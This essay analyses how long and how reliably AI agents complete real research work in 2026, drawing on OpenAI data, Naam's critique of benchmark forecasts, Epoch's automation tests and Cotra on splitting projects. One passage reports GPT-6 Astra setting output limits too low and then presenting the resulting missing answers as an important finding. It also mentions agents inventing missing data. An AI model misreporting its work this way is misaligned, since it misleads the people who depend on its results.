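Agents can be valuable without being able to work alone. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, describing an earlier OpenAI report, says that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months had needed at least one human intervention. Yet when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, and OpenAI hasn't shown that more agent hours produce proportionally more research. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but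 the available computing power had also grown.

A curve of METR's kind, drawn through the middle of each time band, turns OpenAI's percentages into rough time horizons:

| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These estimates are crude because each curve has only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. The 50% horizon for October is close to the 2 hours and 17 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5 in August 2025. By that measure, agents at OpenAI did about as well on everyday research in October 2026 as GPT-5 had done on METR's tasks 14 months earlier. The 50% workplace horizon doubled about every five months, compared with 3.6 months in METR's latest trend, while the 80% horizon hardly improved.

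### Naam's case against the forecasts

Naam (2026) uses data of this kind to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that popular forecasts badly overestimate what agents can do. Naam used internal figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the longest research tasks that agents can complete with an 80% success rate. The published ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

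Naam then compared these horizons with the ones that benchmarks predict for the same models. The predictions come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, converted into METR's hours. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, were more than 110 times as long. Naam found that the gap widened between June and October, and attributes much of it to benchmarks that favor clear-cut tasks over messy real work.

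One of three objections Naam lists from critics is that the index may be a poor basis for predicting time horizons. Even an error by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for METR's horizons would only reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to 14, though a bad conversion from the index could add to that error.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison. Naam criticizes Anthropic for not publishing equally detailed data. According to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study in November found that AI might be making progress at Anthropic twice as fast. But such a lead wouldn't explain why OpenAI's and Google's models do so much worse at work than their benchmark scores predict.

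The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Suppose 15% of the jobs that researchers delegate can't be finished without help, for instance because a file is missing or the request rests on a mistake. An agent would then have to complete 94% of the remaining jobs to succeed at 80% overall. If more than 20% of jobs were impossible, the agent could never reach 80%, however short the jobs were. Impossible jobs affect the 50% horizon much less, since at the same 15% share the agent would need to complete only 59% of the remaining jobs. This could be one reason the 80% horizon in OpenAI's data hardly changed while the 50% horizon more than doubled.

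Employees have to deal with such jobs, even though a benchmark designer would remove them. Someone who notices that a file is missing and asks for it has done the right thing, but a measure of unaided success would count that as a failure. Inventing the missing data is much worse. Naam's argument would be stronger with figures that separated agents that ask for missing data from agents that invent it, especially since language models have often failed to recognize impossible planning problems.

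The comparison also mixes different kinds of work. METR had reported in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that use a visual computer interface than for software, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The factor of 33 between METR's software tasks and everyday research is a strong reason not to use the software horizon to predict when agents will be able to do a researcher's job, as many of the forecasts do. It does not prove that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because horizons can differ this much between kinds of work.

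### Work that almost meets the standard

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, including graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees, using a list of requirements for each task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could leave the task to the model.

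In October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 studied many examples and produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer drew a simple one.

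When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. All the steps had been carried out and no program had reported an error, but a person who wondered why so many answers were missing would probably have found the cause in minutes.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November test met the employee standard, not even the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capabilities index. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI research, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

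Models that score 65% may have met the easier requirements first, so more than a third of the work may remain. But the strict standard can hide how quickly the result might change. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time, it meets all ten in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per requirement, it would meet all ten in about 60%. Hong and colleagues expect models to pass the full standard on more and more tasks, and one model had already done so. They removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the tasks that models master also keeps the average score down, so a future score of 65% could reflect much harder work.

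### Can agents divide the longest projects among themselves?

Agents might not need ever longer time horizons to take on the largest projects. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that human work becomes easier to split up as it gets longer. A one-hour repair to a program is nearly impossible to divide because each change depends on the one before. A month-long project has parts that different people can build at the same time, and a project that takes years almost always has separate milestones and teams. If this pattern held completely, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Some would plan and assign the work, others would do it, and all would keep records for the others to use.

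Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that long projects can always be divided into smaller tasks. Members of a human team share an understanding of the project that their task lists leave out. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needed this understanding might take two months. A mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture may not be divisible at all. But AI agents are cheaper and more patient than people, and could write far more documentation than any human team would tolerate.

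Cotra's forecasts show how hard the pace is to predict. In January 2026, Cotra expected the leading 50% horizon on METR's software tasks to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66, and Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. METR's November results suggest a horizon of a working week, which is between the two forecasts.

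### Goals, judgment and experience

Better accuracy helps once an agent has a goal, a way to notice errors and the knowledge the job requires. People who doubt that steady gains are enough usually point to tasks where the agent lacks one of these.

In the concert website example, the user chose the goal. An employee might ask whether visitors want a date filter or would rather see concerts near their home. Choosing a goal means comparing plans that lead to different ends, which no validator can do because it needs a goal before it can start. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. This is mixed evidence for the doubters, because the models did worse at the part that looks more like ordinary planning.

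Judgment is also hard to train without quick feedback, and models showed this weakness on METR's judgment tasks. Optimists can point to the improving ratings of AI-designed evaluations and expect practice on checkable tasks to carry over to judgment. Skeptics can reply that a model may learn what a good proposal looks like without learning which proposals succeed, as happened with the research ideas that Si and colleagues tested.

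The last of these gaps is learning on the job. After six months, an employee knows which colleague to ask, which old program breaks easily and which requests the boss doesn't really mean. A commercial agent can keep notes and summaries, but its network normally stays the same between versions, so it has to rebuild its understanding of the project from what the harness puts into the prompt. In ARC-AGI-3, preserving the model's earlier reasoning made a large difference within a single game. Optimists take this as a sign that better memory software will be enough. Skeptics doubt that notes can replace the kind of learning that changes how a person sees a problem, and they expect agents to keep working like new employees until developers can safely update the network as it works.

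Steady gains also depend on continued investment. Part of the recent acceleration may have come from developers rapidly increasing the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning. They can't keep multiplying that share once it makes up most of the total, so progress could slow even if current methods lack nothing essential. Progress could also speed up if agents make AI research faster.

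The two views lead to different predictions for the next few years. If unreliability is the main obstacle, the success rates in OpenAI's data should keep rising in both time bands, the 80% horizon should start to lengthen, and difficult coding should catch up with monitoring. If agents need new abilities, their horizons on checkable software tasks can keep doubling while people still have to step in on open-ended work about as often as before. Learning on the job would be the easiest of the three abilities to test. A company could keep the same version of a model on one project for six months and compare how often people had to correct it in the first and last months.
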